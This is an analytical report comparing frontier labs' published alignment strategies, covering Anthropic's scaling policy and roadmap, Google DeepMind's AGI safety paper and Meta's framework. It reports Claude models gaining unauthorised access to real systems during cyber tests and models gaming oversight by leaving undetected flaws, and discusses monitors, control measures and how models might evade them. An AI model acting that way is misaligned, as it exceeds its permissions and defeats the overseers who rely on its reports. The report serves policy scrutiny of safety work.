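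The audits also have to keep working as models improve. If models learn to recognise tests, different kinds of audit may all fail together.

Neither essay commits Anthropic to anything. Bowman wrote in *The Checklist* that "nothing here is a firm commitment on behalf of Anthropic" and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. But he drew heavily on discussions with the company's leadership and had permission to share the essay. Essays like these are good evidence of how a lab's researchers think, but not of what the lab will do. Parts of *The Checklist* are also out of date because it relies on a promise to pause that Anthropic has since dropped. Officials can best use such essays by asking the company which parts it endorses.

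### The Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures alone. In exchange, it required itself to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, both of which were new.

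The roadmap is a public list of goals with target dates. It covers security (protecting models from theft and sabotage), safeguards (preventing misuse), alignment and policy. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and hopes that announcing them will force departments with other priorities to cooperate. Anthropic has to report whether it meets each goal and keep old versions of the roadmap available. The goals are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic may change them at any time, though it promises to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because it cannot meet it.

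The public roadmap is also incomplete, because Anthropic redacts it to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. Anthropic shares the full version with all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. This is a real check, since several thousand people can see if the public version misleads, but staff can't easily tell outsiders what the redacted parts contain.

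Anthropic's Risk Reports, issued every three to six months, cover the current dangers of its deployed models and certain internal ones, the evidence about what those models can do, and the measures in place. Anthropic must also estimate the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. The practice grew out of reports on sabotage, where a model secretly undermines the people using it. Anthropic published a sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy made broader reports compulsory.

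The current rules are in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective since 8 July. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report. The board and the trust must also approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends largely on competitors being just as dangerous. Anthropic must disclose when it has redacted a report, and at least 200 employees must see the unredacted text. Before July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to see it.

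Outside review is compulsory only when the trust asks for it, or when a report both covers a model that can automate AI research, by Anthropic's demanding definition, and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a report meets that description.

The most useful rule for someone looking for an alignment strategy is that each Risk Report must discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals Anthropic missed. The report must also outline how the company plans to keep managing the risks.

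### GovAI's view of the new policy

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund assessed version 3.0 in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post on the research blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They described their initial reaction as "rather negative". They were mainly concerned that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, which made it more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A lab that publishes a report admitting to high risk and then releases the model anyway does not send everyone else the credible warning that announcing a pause would.

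They also worried about trust, because many people had thought the promise was binding and Anthropic had not corrected them, even though earlier versions contained an escape clause for cases where competitors were less careful. Other companies might now weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions.

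Williams and Freund's view became more positive as they studied the policy. They thought the competitive problem was real, and that Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. Using the escape clause would have given the company a reason to understate the risk it was adding, so being honest about its limits seemed better to them. Existing safeguards stayed in place, and Anthropic added a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost was similar. Williams and Freund thought Risk Reports were a clear improvement because they covered internal models and explained the company's decisions, which no other frontier lab did in a structured way.

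They also gave the roadmap much of the credit. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to meet demanding future standards that it never clearly defined. The roadmap's concrete near-term goals made it easier to see whether the company was making progress.

That assessment was fair in March 2026, when Williams and Freund last updated it. It is weaker now for alignment, because the roadmap no longer has its only dated alignment goal. They had suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or spending for its roadmap goals. Such a commitment would at least have shown how much work continued after the goal disappeared.

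### The alignment goal that Anthropic retired

The goal was called "Upholding Claude's Constitution". Claude is Anthropic's family of models, and the constitution is its model specification. In the May 2026 version of the roadmap, Anthropic set a target date of 1 October 2026 and said it wanted to make its existing measures "more complete and systematic". On 19 October it reported the results and retired the goal.

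| What Anthropic promised | What Anthropic reported on 19 October |
|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | It had done so |
| Run a systematic oversight process over its training data | It checked a representative sample, found nothing that existing reviews were missing, and stopped running the process routinely |
| Assess whether Claude's behaviour fits the constitution | An automated assessment measures this, and Anthropic reports the result for every model assessed |
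| Use interpretability research in those assessments | Evidence from it features in all recent system cards |
| Validate its methods on intentionally misaligned models | It did this and published findings in Risk Reports, but less extensively than it had intended |

The goal was close to an official version of Bowman's bumpers, with several kinds of audits and a way to test them. By its own account, Anthropic did most of what it had promised. It was least thorough in testing the audits, which is probably the most important part. Without enough of these stress tests, which OpenAI's Superalignment team had also planned, nobody can tell whether a clean audit means that the model is aligned or that the audit can't detect misalignment.

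Anthropic checked data and rewards from post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text, and a later rerun on a sample of training data also flagged nothing. Yet Kaplan acknowledged in December that flawed reinforcement learning environments had contributed to some recent incidents. Both can be true, because the sample may have missed the flawed environments, or the check may have looked for conflicts with the constitution when the fault was an exercise that rewarded cheating. In either case, finding nothing is a weak reason to stop the process.

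The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic retired its alignment goal seven weeks after it had partly blamed alignment problems for security incidents involving its models. On 30 July, it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another a few days later. The models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards, and in the first three cases a misconfigured test environment had let them onto the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models engaged in motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

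Anthropic explained that it wanted to spend more time reflecting on which goals are most effective for alignment. It promised to publish more of its thinking but gave no date. Its one remaining specific promise is to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Anthropic had already loosened that promise in July, in a change it described as a clarification. The 90 days used to start with an internal update to the constitution but now start at deployment, which may be much later.

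The roadmap still has five dated goals, one of which partly concerns alignment. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants an "eyes on everything" system that keeps central records of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for problems, including misbehaviour by Anthropic's own models. The scaling policy adds that the system should look for training data that conflicts with the constitution. The system could prove more valuable than the oversight process Anthropic abandoned, but it is meant to detect misalignment, and the roadmap has no dated goal for preventing it.

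That arguably falls short of the policy, in which Anthropic says its roadmaps will describe "concrete plans" for progress in all four areas. The current roadmap also still includes "systematic alignment audits" among the things Anthropic expects to be doing by the time AI can automate top-level research, perhaps in early 2027. Anthropic may be preparing a better alignment goal. The next Risk Report should help settle this, since it has to cover changes to the roadmap. The last known report is dated August 2026, so the next is due by the end of February 2027.

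### Goals met, moved and dropped

This history is possible only because Anthropic keeps a log. Each entry has a date and a reason. A separate page, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, preserves the original wording of former goals. The main entries up to 19 October are below.

| Goal | Target date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security research projects | Before the May version | Anthropic reported success on 2 April and set more detailed goals |
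| Write an internal report on data retention | Before the May version | Anthropic finished it on 29 March |
| Set a new data retention goal, or announce that there would be none | 10 May | Anthropic announced on 5 May that there would be none |
| Complete the first phase of the moonshot projects | 15 May, later 30 September | Anthropic moved the date on 5 May and reported on 19 October that it had "broadly achieved" the goal |
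| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July | Anthropic said on 8 July that its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal |
| Build an internal team or system better at finding jailbreaks than outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Anthropic finished on 6 October |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October | Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October |

An outsider can learn a lot by comparing an entry with the original goal. The clearest success is the goal on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and it had said in advance that it would compare its own findings with theirs. It then ran an automated system on the same eight questions against three generations of its biological weapons safeguards. The system did better than the outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Each attempt took it a day or two,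 while the outsiders had weeks or months. Anthropic still assessed its own results, but a reader can see what it measured.

The moonshot entry shows how vague a word like "broadly" can be. One project was to build a mock research environment with extreme security. Anthropic built prototypes to find out how much such security would slow its work, but did not focus on equally strong physical security. Whether that counts as meeting the goal depends on how important physical security was to the goal. The delay was easier to judge because Anthropic announced it ten days before the deadline and explained that it had moved people to more urgent security work.

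The alignment goal had no test like the one for jailbreaks. "More complete and systematic" sets no threshold, so Anthropic could report progress without anyone being able to say whether it had met the goal. Anthropic posted the verdict 18 days after the target date.

In *The Checklist*, Bowman proposed a test for the scaling policy that also works well for the roadmap. The policy is well written if another company that adopted it, under a leader who thinks worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense, would still behave safely or at least fail very visibly. The roadmap does reasonably well on visibility, because a sceptic who dropped a goal would have to record it. It would do little to make the sceptic behave safely, since they could drop every goal in turn and still follow the rules.

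As of 24 November, the log had no entries after 19 October. Anthropic last updated its scaling policy page on 2 December, when version 3.4 was still current. The next of two upcoming policy goals, a proposal on outside evaluators working inside labs, is due on 15 December. The other, on the pace of AI development, is due on 15 January 2027, and Anthropic can meet it by explaining why it decided not to publish anything.

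Judged by the five test questions, the policy and roadmap together do well on authorship, future systems, and being public and current. They do less well on methods since October, and they describe no evidence that would show Anthropic's alignment approach was failing. *Core Views* is stronger on methods and assumptions, but its list of techniques dates from 2023. Anthropic has published most of an alignment strategy, but readers have to put it together from separate documents.

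### The delay of November 2026

Dario Amodei (2026) restated the reasoning behind Anthropic on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic builds frontier AI carefully so that pressure from job candidates, customers and the media will lead other labs to copy its safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". This works best for a company in the lead, but Amodei admits that being in the lead also speeds up the field. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. This repeats the pessimistic scenario of 2023, and like the earlier version it does not specify what would trigger a stop.

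Most of the essay's proposals are for legislation, but Amodei also announced several steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it therefore delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if necessary. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff away from advancing capabilities, many of them to alignment.

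Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei presents this wait as a small first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement.

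The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long these steps would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the six-week training delay would set back their arrival by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models during the delay, so the delayed model starts from a better position.

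The 14-day wait would have more effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout the automation of AI research. By the group's median estimates, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Any error in the model would affect both results, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

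These estimates fall far short of what Amodei hoped for. He argued in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Nobody expects one company's six-week delay to provide that, and Amodei wants governments and other labs to help. But the AI Futures Project thinks even a year or two would not be enough to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence. It favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher, comparing Anthropic in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

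However, the value of the delay depends on more than its length. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve its security and alignment before training, and 100 extra people might achieve a good deal in six weeks even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. The forecasts do not estimate what those people would achieve.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that the delay is what it appears to be. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if such a public claim were false. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of employees, who would be better able to check.

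The announcement and Amodei's earlier essay on interpretability share a weakness, which is that both appeared on his personal blog. The announcement carries more weight because he used "we" to report decisions the company had already made. But he also wrote that Anthropic hopes to formalise these steps "over time", so for now none of them binds the company as its scaling policy does.

The delay is still the closest Anthropic has come to publishing an answer to the question about failure. The company judged that its alignment was not good enough for the next generation of models, and it waited. In the passage announcing the delay, Amodei gave no measure of the standard Anthropic had set or of how far it had fallen short. An official could ask for both before pretraining begins in January, and ask who will decide whether the company is ready.

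## Google DeepMind's published strategy

Google DeepMind has put most of its alignment strategy into one technical paper of more than 100 pages, published in April 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) explains how the lab hopes to build AGI without severe harm, meaning harm serious enough to significantly damage humanity. The 30 authors, who include DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, present the approach as the lab's rather than their own. The AGI they describe would do at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

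Google DeepMind aims to address severe harms before they occur because it considers waiting for the first case too dangerous. With most technologies, by contrast, a developer can release a product in stages and fix whatever goes wrong. Acting early means acting on little evidence, so some precautions will turn out to be useless or counterproductive. Google DeepMind therefore works now on the risks it can foresee from current methods and defers more speculative ones until there is more evidence. This explains much of what its strategy leaves out, including most of the problem of superintelligence.

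### Four areas of risk

The authors sort risks by what causes the harm, because different causes need different remedies:

- **Misuse:** a person tells the AI to do harm, such as a hacker who uses it to attack critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. For example, it gives answers that survive human checking although it knows they are wrong.
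- **Mistakes:** the AI does harm without realising it. An AI running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

"Knowingly" has a very broad meaning here. It covers a model whose training has led it to believe that a harmful action is good, so a model can be misaligned without lying.

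The strategy deals only with misuse and misalignment. Google DeepMind expects ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and gradual release, to address most mistakes. It leaves out structural risks because each needs its own solution, often involving new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create alone.

Google DeepMind's strategy covers only part of what people usually mean by loss of control. It covers an AI escaping human control against its developer's wishes, which DeepMind counts as misalignment. People could also lose control by gradually handing over too many decisions to AI, but DeepMind classes this as a structural risk and sets it aside. A lab could therefore carry out the strategy successfully and still contribute to this gradual loss of control.

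Google DeepMind relies on its Frontier Safety Framework to address misuse. The lab tests models for dangerous abilities, restricts access to the models that have them, protects those models from theft, and then tries to break its own safeguards.

### Five assumptions about how AI will develop

Google DeepMind lists its assumptions and defends them at length, which makes the strategy much easier to check. It says what would follow if the first or last assumption in this table were false. The other entries in the right-hand column are this report's inferences from the purpose each assumption serves.

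| Assumption | What the lab does because of it | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep using today's basic approach, in which AI learns from growing amounts of computing power and data | It concentrates on measures that fit into current training | If progress stalls, much of the research loses its relevance, but so does much of the danger. If a different approach takes over, the lab has to rethink its strategy fundamentally |
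| AI will not stop improving at human level | It uses AI to help people oversee AI | People could supervise AI without much help for longer |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, and it could be by 2030 | It prefers measures it can put in place at short notice | If powerful AI is decades away, slower research with stronger guarantees may be a better investment |
| Automated research could greatly speed up AI progress | It expects AI to take on more of the safety research | Researchers have more time to notice and fix problems |
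| AI will not suddenly become far more capable without a similarly large increase in computing power or research effort | It tests its approach as it goes and defers distant problems | The lab is very likely to meet a major problem that it failed to foresee |

The last assumption matters most because it is DeepMind's reason for deferring problems. It still allows for fast progress. If automated researchers did ten years' worth of work in one year, AI could improve smoothly relative to the effort and still make a decade of progress in that year. Deferring problems would then be safe only if safety research sped up too. DeepMind expects automation to help safety and capabilities research about equally at first, since both involve tasks such as running experiments, but does not know whether that will last.

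Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's similar view on the grounds that AI has already made several sudden jumps. That objection would also count against Google DeepMind's version, but only if the jumps were out of proportion to the computing power and effort behind them.

### Training an aligned model

The lab's first line of defence is to train a model that has the right goals. To do this, it must judge the model's work accurately, use those judgments to train it, and make sure the good behaviour carries over to new situations.

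The strategy centres on its first step, amplified oversight, which aims for a judgment of the AI's output as good as a person would give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for it and had unlimited time to think about them. For example, someone asked to rate a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, may be unable to tell a brilliant move from a blunder without understanding the reasons for it. The AI helps to supply those reasons. In one version, two copies of a model try to point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge.

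An example with invented numbers shows why this could work. Suppose a model is writing a long computer program and can save effort by leaving in a subtle flaw. It gains 1 point of reward if the judge misses the flaw and loses 3 if the judge catches it, while honest work scores 0. A judge working alone catches 10% of such flaws, so leaving one in earns an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, and training teaches the model to do it. When a second copy of the model points out flaws, the judge catches 80%. Leaving one in then earns an average of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, and training discourages it. With these rewards, the judge only needs to catch more than a quarter of the flaws for honest work to score higher on average.

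The judge also only has to recognise the flaw when someone explains it, rather than find it unaided. OpenAI's 2022 result on AI-written criticism supports this for fairly simple work. The method could still fail if the judge can't follow the explanation, or if both copies have the same blind spot. Shah and colleagues describe it as reducing hard questions to easier ones that they "hypothesize can be supervised". They note that people can be systematically biased even about simple questions, and suggest modelling and correcting for these biases if they turn out to matter.

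Next, the lab uses the judgments to train the model. Reinforcement learning may be enough, but Google DeepMind also suggests training on written criticism, which contains more information than a score.

The third step, robust training, is needed because a model can behave well in training and badly elsewhere. Developers look for situations in which the model fails, train it on those, and keep doing so after release. According to the Future of Life Institute, the lab's safety team wrote in 2024 that its main research bets "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk", and that even perfect amplified oversight would not be enough in situations unfamiliar to the model. The 2025 paper is largely an attempt to fix these problems.

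### Limiting the damage if training fails

The lab's second line of defence is meant for cases where training has failed and the model is misaligned. Developers treat the model much as a company would treat an employee it doesn't trust, limiting what it can access, recording what it does and running it in isolated environments. An automated monitor that takes little compute checks the model's work and passes anything suspicious to a more capable monitor that takes more compute. Developers use amplified oversight for the hardest cases.

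The paper warns against using the monitor's verdicts to train the model, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. OpenAI doesn't supervise its models' chains of thought for the same reason.

Three other kinds of research support both lines of defence. Measuring a model's uncertainty can show developers where it needs more training or checking. Developers can choose safer designs that make a model somewhat less useful, for example by having it check with its user before doing anything important that it can't undo. Interpretability might one day reveal a misaligned model that passes every test, though Google DeepMind said in 2025 that interpretability could not yet do this.

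### How safety cases would join the parts

The lab would need a safety case before relying on any of these measures. Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of safety case for misalignment, each using evidence from a different part of the strategy.

| Argument | Where the evidence comes from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model could not cause severe harm even if it tried | Tests of dangerous abilities | It may soon stop being true |
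| The lab would notice harmful behaviour and stop it in time | Monitoring, security and tests in which a team makes a model try to do harm | The AI monitors might be misaligned too and fail to report it |
| Training gave the model the intended goals | Amplified oversight and robust training | Nobody knows how to show that training covered enough situations |
| The lab understands the model well enough to certify that its outputs are safe | Interpretability | Researchers are far from being able to do this |

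The lab would also run alignment stress tests, in which a separate team tries to disprove one of the strategy's assumptions. If the team succeeded, the lab would know not to rely on that assumption.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" describes itself as "a roadmap rather than a solution", a research agenda with many open problems. It also treats governance as at least as important as the technical work, partly because one lab's caution achieves little if a less careful competitor moves ahead. The Future of Life Institute found that neither Google DeepMind nor any other company it listed had estimated how likely its strategy was to succeed.

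Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that there were still no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Labs report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. Until that changes, a lab can argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm or that it would catch the model in time, but it can't say with much confidence that the model has the right goals.

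### Whether this is a plan for superintelligence

Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, has debated this online with a critic in a personal capacity. He doesn't think it makes sense to "have a plan" as people in AI safety usually mean it. In his experience, a roadmap suits a project of up to about ten person-years of research, but not a large and complex one. He says start-ups doing something new aren't usually advised to have one either. If he has a plan, it is to forecast capabilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat.

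One objection is that humanity may get only one chance with an AI powerful enough to take over. Shah accepts that a lab's methods must at some point carry over from AI systems that can't take over to ones that can, and that the lab must have dealt with the problems by then. But he thinks that step is much smaller than the one from Gemini 3, a recent Google model when he wrote, to superintelligence. A lab that stays ahead of each step therefore doesn't need to solve the whole problem today. Shah thinks the paper's lines of defence could work even for superintelligence, mainly through training, though he expects surprises.

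The critic replied that large, important projects normally start with a rough account of how they could succeed. The more detailed the account, the better people can check whether it is consistent and likely to work. The critic offered to bet at ten to one that projects like the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had such an account early on, even if many details later changed. The critic thought Shah's alternative amounts to working the plan out along the way and having AI do much of the alignment research. The critic allowed that there might be good arguments for that, but argued that the lab should then say loudly, to its own leadership and to the public, that it has no roadmap for misaligned superintelligence. Its leaders could change course, or use the admission to argue against an AI race.

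Shah and the critic were closer on what counts as a plan than on anything else. The critic would accept as a plan a list of the core technical problems with plausible solutions to try, even if researchers later discarded all of those solutions. Shah answered that the paper easily meets that standard, though in his experience people in AI safety mean something quite different by a plan. He would also count his own forecasting and iterating as a plan if critics count having AI do the alignment work. They still disagree about whether the paper covers the problems that would arise with superintelligence.

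Shah is more convincing than his critic about AGI at the level the paper describes, because the paper names problems, methods and assumptions in detail. He also complained that almost nobody outside the lab seems to care whether its approach is consistent or likely to work. The critic relied on an AI-written summary of the paper, which supports that complaint.

On superintelligence, the published text supports the critic. Shah recalled that the "novel risks" the paper sets aside were meant to be risks other than misalignment. But the paper also defers goal drift, in which a powerful model's goals change as it learns on the job, and this could make the model misaligned. The paper treats goal drift as unlikely for the time being because the models of early 2025 were poor at learning while running. It also says human oversight could work for a system moderately more capable than people, "even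 if it would not work with superintelligence".

Google DeepMind proposes to align superintelligence by "bootstrapping", in which each generation of aligned AI helps to align the next. Only the training side of the strategy makes this possible, because an aligned model would try its best to align its successor, while a misaligned one, even under close guard, might sabotage the research in ways that people would struggle to detect. The training methods therefore have to work before AI takes over most of the alignment research.

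Google DeepMind's approach is close to OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by saying that automation should speed up alignment research, not be its main goal. But they also expect AI eventually to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety, so the two approaches differ mostly in what should happen first.

One of the paper's own examples suggests that people can sometimes plan for problems they haven't seen yet. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not safely wait and see, so they ruled it out by theoretical analysis, which first required stating the problem precisely. Google DeepMind could do the same for superintelligence by publishing a dated list of the problems it foresees, with the signs that each is getting close. That would meet the critic's standard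 and suit Shah's method, because outsiders can only judge forecasts if the lab writes them down.

### Whether the 2025 paper still stands

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a revision or replacement of the paper in the 20 months since. Its more recent documents mostly build on it.

The clearest example is the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. In 2025 the framework was described as the way the lab put its *misuse* strategy into practice. The current version also has rules for misalignment, which it treats together with the risks from AI that does AI research. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) lists two critical thresholds in this area. A model reaches one if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other if it can fully automate the work of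 any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. A lower threshold covers stealth and situational awareness, which are roughly a model's ability to act unnoticed and to understand its own circumstances.

When a model reaches a critical threshold, the lab must draw on a safety case to assess the remaining risk. It must judge that risk acceptable before it releases the model or puts it to high-risk internal use, but not before developing it further. At the lower threshold, it can also accept a model if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Cotra says there are no settled methods for making that sort of judgment. An independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the new version an improvement overall but criticised its reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

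The lab also applies the strategy to its models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has sections on controlling a possibly misaligned model, loss of control, the model's alignment, and the key assumptions behind the assessment. Dragan and Popa, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, also wrote the company's public post about the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

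In the Argon report, Google found no significant overall speed-up in its AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. People remained involved, so the runaway feedback loop that the 2025 paper assumed was plausible had not taken hold at Google by October.

Parts of the paper are now dated. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that the lab's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and toward problems where it can measure progress. The safety case based on fully understanding a model now looks even more distant.

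The lab's researchers have put more emphasis on chain-of-thought monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Shah, Legg and Anca Dragan wrote with researchers from several organisations, called the method promising but possibly fragile. In a September 2026 essay, Shah and Dragan criticised a "worrying" decline in how transparently OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reasons, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). They thought competition might weaken labs' incentive to keep reasoning readable, and that regulation could help. They also thought labs could keep building more capable models if they designed them for transparency. The essay doesn't count as company strategy, because it appeared on the site of the DeepMind Institute, a forum started by Google researchers, with a notice that its pieces are not Google's official view.

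Statements by the lab's leaders are mostly about the pace of AI and who should oversee it, and neither Hassabis nor Legg described a new approach to alignment. Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026 that AI developers would need robust safeguards to keep control of self-improving systems, and would have to tackle "unknown issues that will only become clearer over time". He signed as co-founder and chief executive, though Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), described the essay as a personal manifesto. His remark about unknown issues fits well with Shah's forecasting and iterating. But Hassabis also said that the field was not giving itself the time and space to get this right, and he wanted a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Legg said in September that capabilities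 must not get ahead of safety, and that Amodei's proposal to slow the release of frontier models was worth considering.

The 2025 paper is therefore still Google DeepMind's alignment strategy, and it passes four of the five test questions, falling short on the one about failure. The paper describes how stress tests could expose a false assumption, and says the lab would have to rethink its approach if the way AI is built changed. It doesn't say what result would show that amplified oversight had stopped working, or what the lab would do with a model it could no longer oversee. Google DeepMind should be asked both questions, and whether it still thinks it is safe to put off dealing with goal drift now that its models are so much more capable.

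## Labs that have published little or nothing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published enough about their alignment strategies for an outsider to test them. For most other labs, the outsider must first find out whether a published strategy exists. It is hard to prove that one doesn't, since a single overlooked web page would refute the claim. But an official can safely say that someone searched certain places on a certain date and found nothing that qualified as a strategy.

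### How to establish an absence

The Future of Life Institute has done the most thorough search so far. For its July 2026 index, it looked for strategies in the official documents, research papers and blog posts of nine companies. It noted whether company leaders had declared a strategy or a safety team had only proposed it, and it left out documents that mainly advise governments. It also sent the companies a survey. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

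Whether a lab counts as having published a strategy depends heavily on the definition. The institute reported "no explicit strategy" even at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because it wanted an explanation of how each would *ensure* that AGI stays aligned or under control. The five questions used in this report are less demanding, and by that standard the three labs have published most or all of a strategy. Any finding that a lab has no published strategy should therefore state the test used.

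There are four main places to search:

1. **The lab's own site**, including its research and policy pages, and the personal blogs and social media accounts of its leaders. For a Chinese lab, this means searching in Chinese too. Archived copies can show whether the lab has removed something.
2. **Documents that the law requires.** California, for example, makes large developers publish a safety framework, which may mention a strategy. Labs can also give frameworks to the European Union's AI Office without publishing them, so a relevant document may exist that the public cannot read.
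3. **Research papers.** Google DeepMind's strategy is a technical paper, and someone who read only the company's announcements could miss it.
4. **Answers to outside surveys.** The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had a plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial. They could answer no, not yet, yes internally, or yes publicly with a link.

Survey answers need checking. Meta said it had a public plan, but the link it gave led to its safety framework. Anthropic chose "yes, internally" and, in the field for explaining why it had not published the plan, linked to a compliance document. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not return the survey, which is not evidence of whether they have a plan.

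The record of a search should include the date, the places and languages covered, the nearest document found and the questions that document leaves unanswered. The date matters because a lab may publish something relevant soon after the search ends. Meta's chief executive published a 6,500-word essay on superintelligence two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

| Lab | Nearest thing to a strategy | Result |
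|---|---|---|
| Meta | Safety framework, April 2026 | Fails on methods and on failure |
| xAI | Safety framework, August 2025 | No strategy found by 3 June 2026 |
| Mistral | Shared international commitments, 2024 | No strategy found by 3 June 2026 |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | Shared Chinese industry commitments, 2025 | No strategy found by 3 June 2026 |
| Z.ai | A strategy it says it has internally | Not public by 3 June 2026 |
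| Microsoft | Essay on "humanist superintelligence", November 2025 | The essay fails on methods and on failure; other documents need a search |
| Amazon and Nvidia | Safety frameworks | Need a search |
| Safe Superintelligence | Founding statement, June 2024 | The statement fails on methods and on failure; other documents need a search |
| Moonshot | Not established | Needs a search |

### Meta

Meta has published more than any other lab in the table. The second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, is the first to cover loss of control. It concentrates on how this could begin with Meta losing the ability to evaluate a model before release or to monitor one in operation.

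Meta tests for both in two stages. It first checks for basic abilities, such as consistently finishing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or carrying out a competing side task without doing much worse at the main one. A model that has any of these abilities goes on to harder tests, which check, for example, whether it can do the research of a senior engineer improving Meta's AI or get past a monitoring system unnoticed.

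These tests could warn Meta that it is about to lose control of a model, but Meta says much less about how it would keep control. Its near-term priorities are to detect such behaviour better, prepare safety cases in advance, research ways to keep models monitorable, and track how much AI is speeding up AI progress. None of these is a method for training a model to have the right goals. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the same weakness in twelve companies' frameworks, which mostly offered open research directions instead of measures against loss of control.

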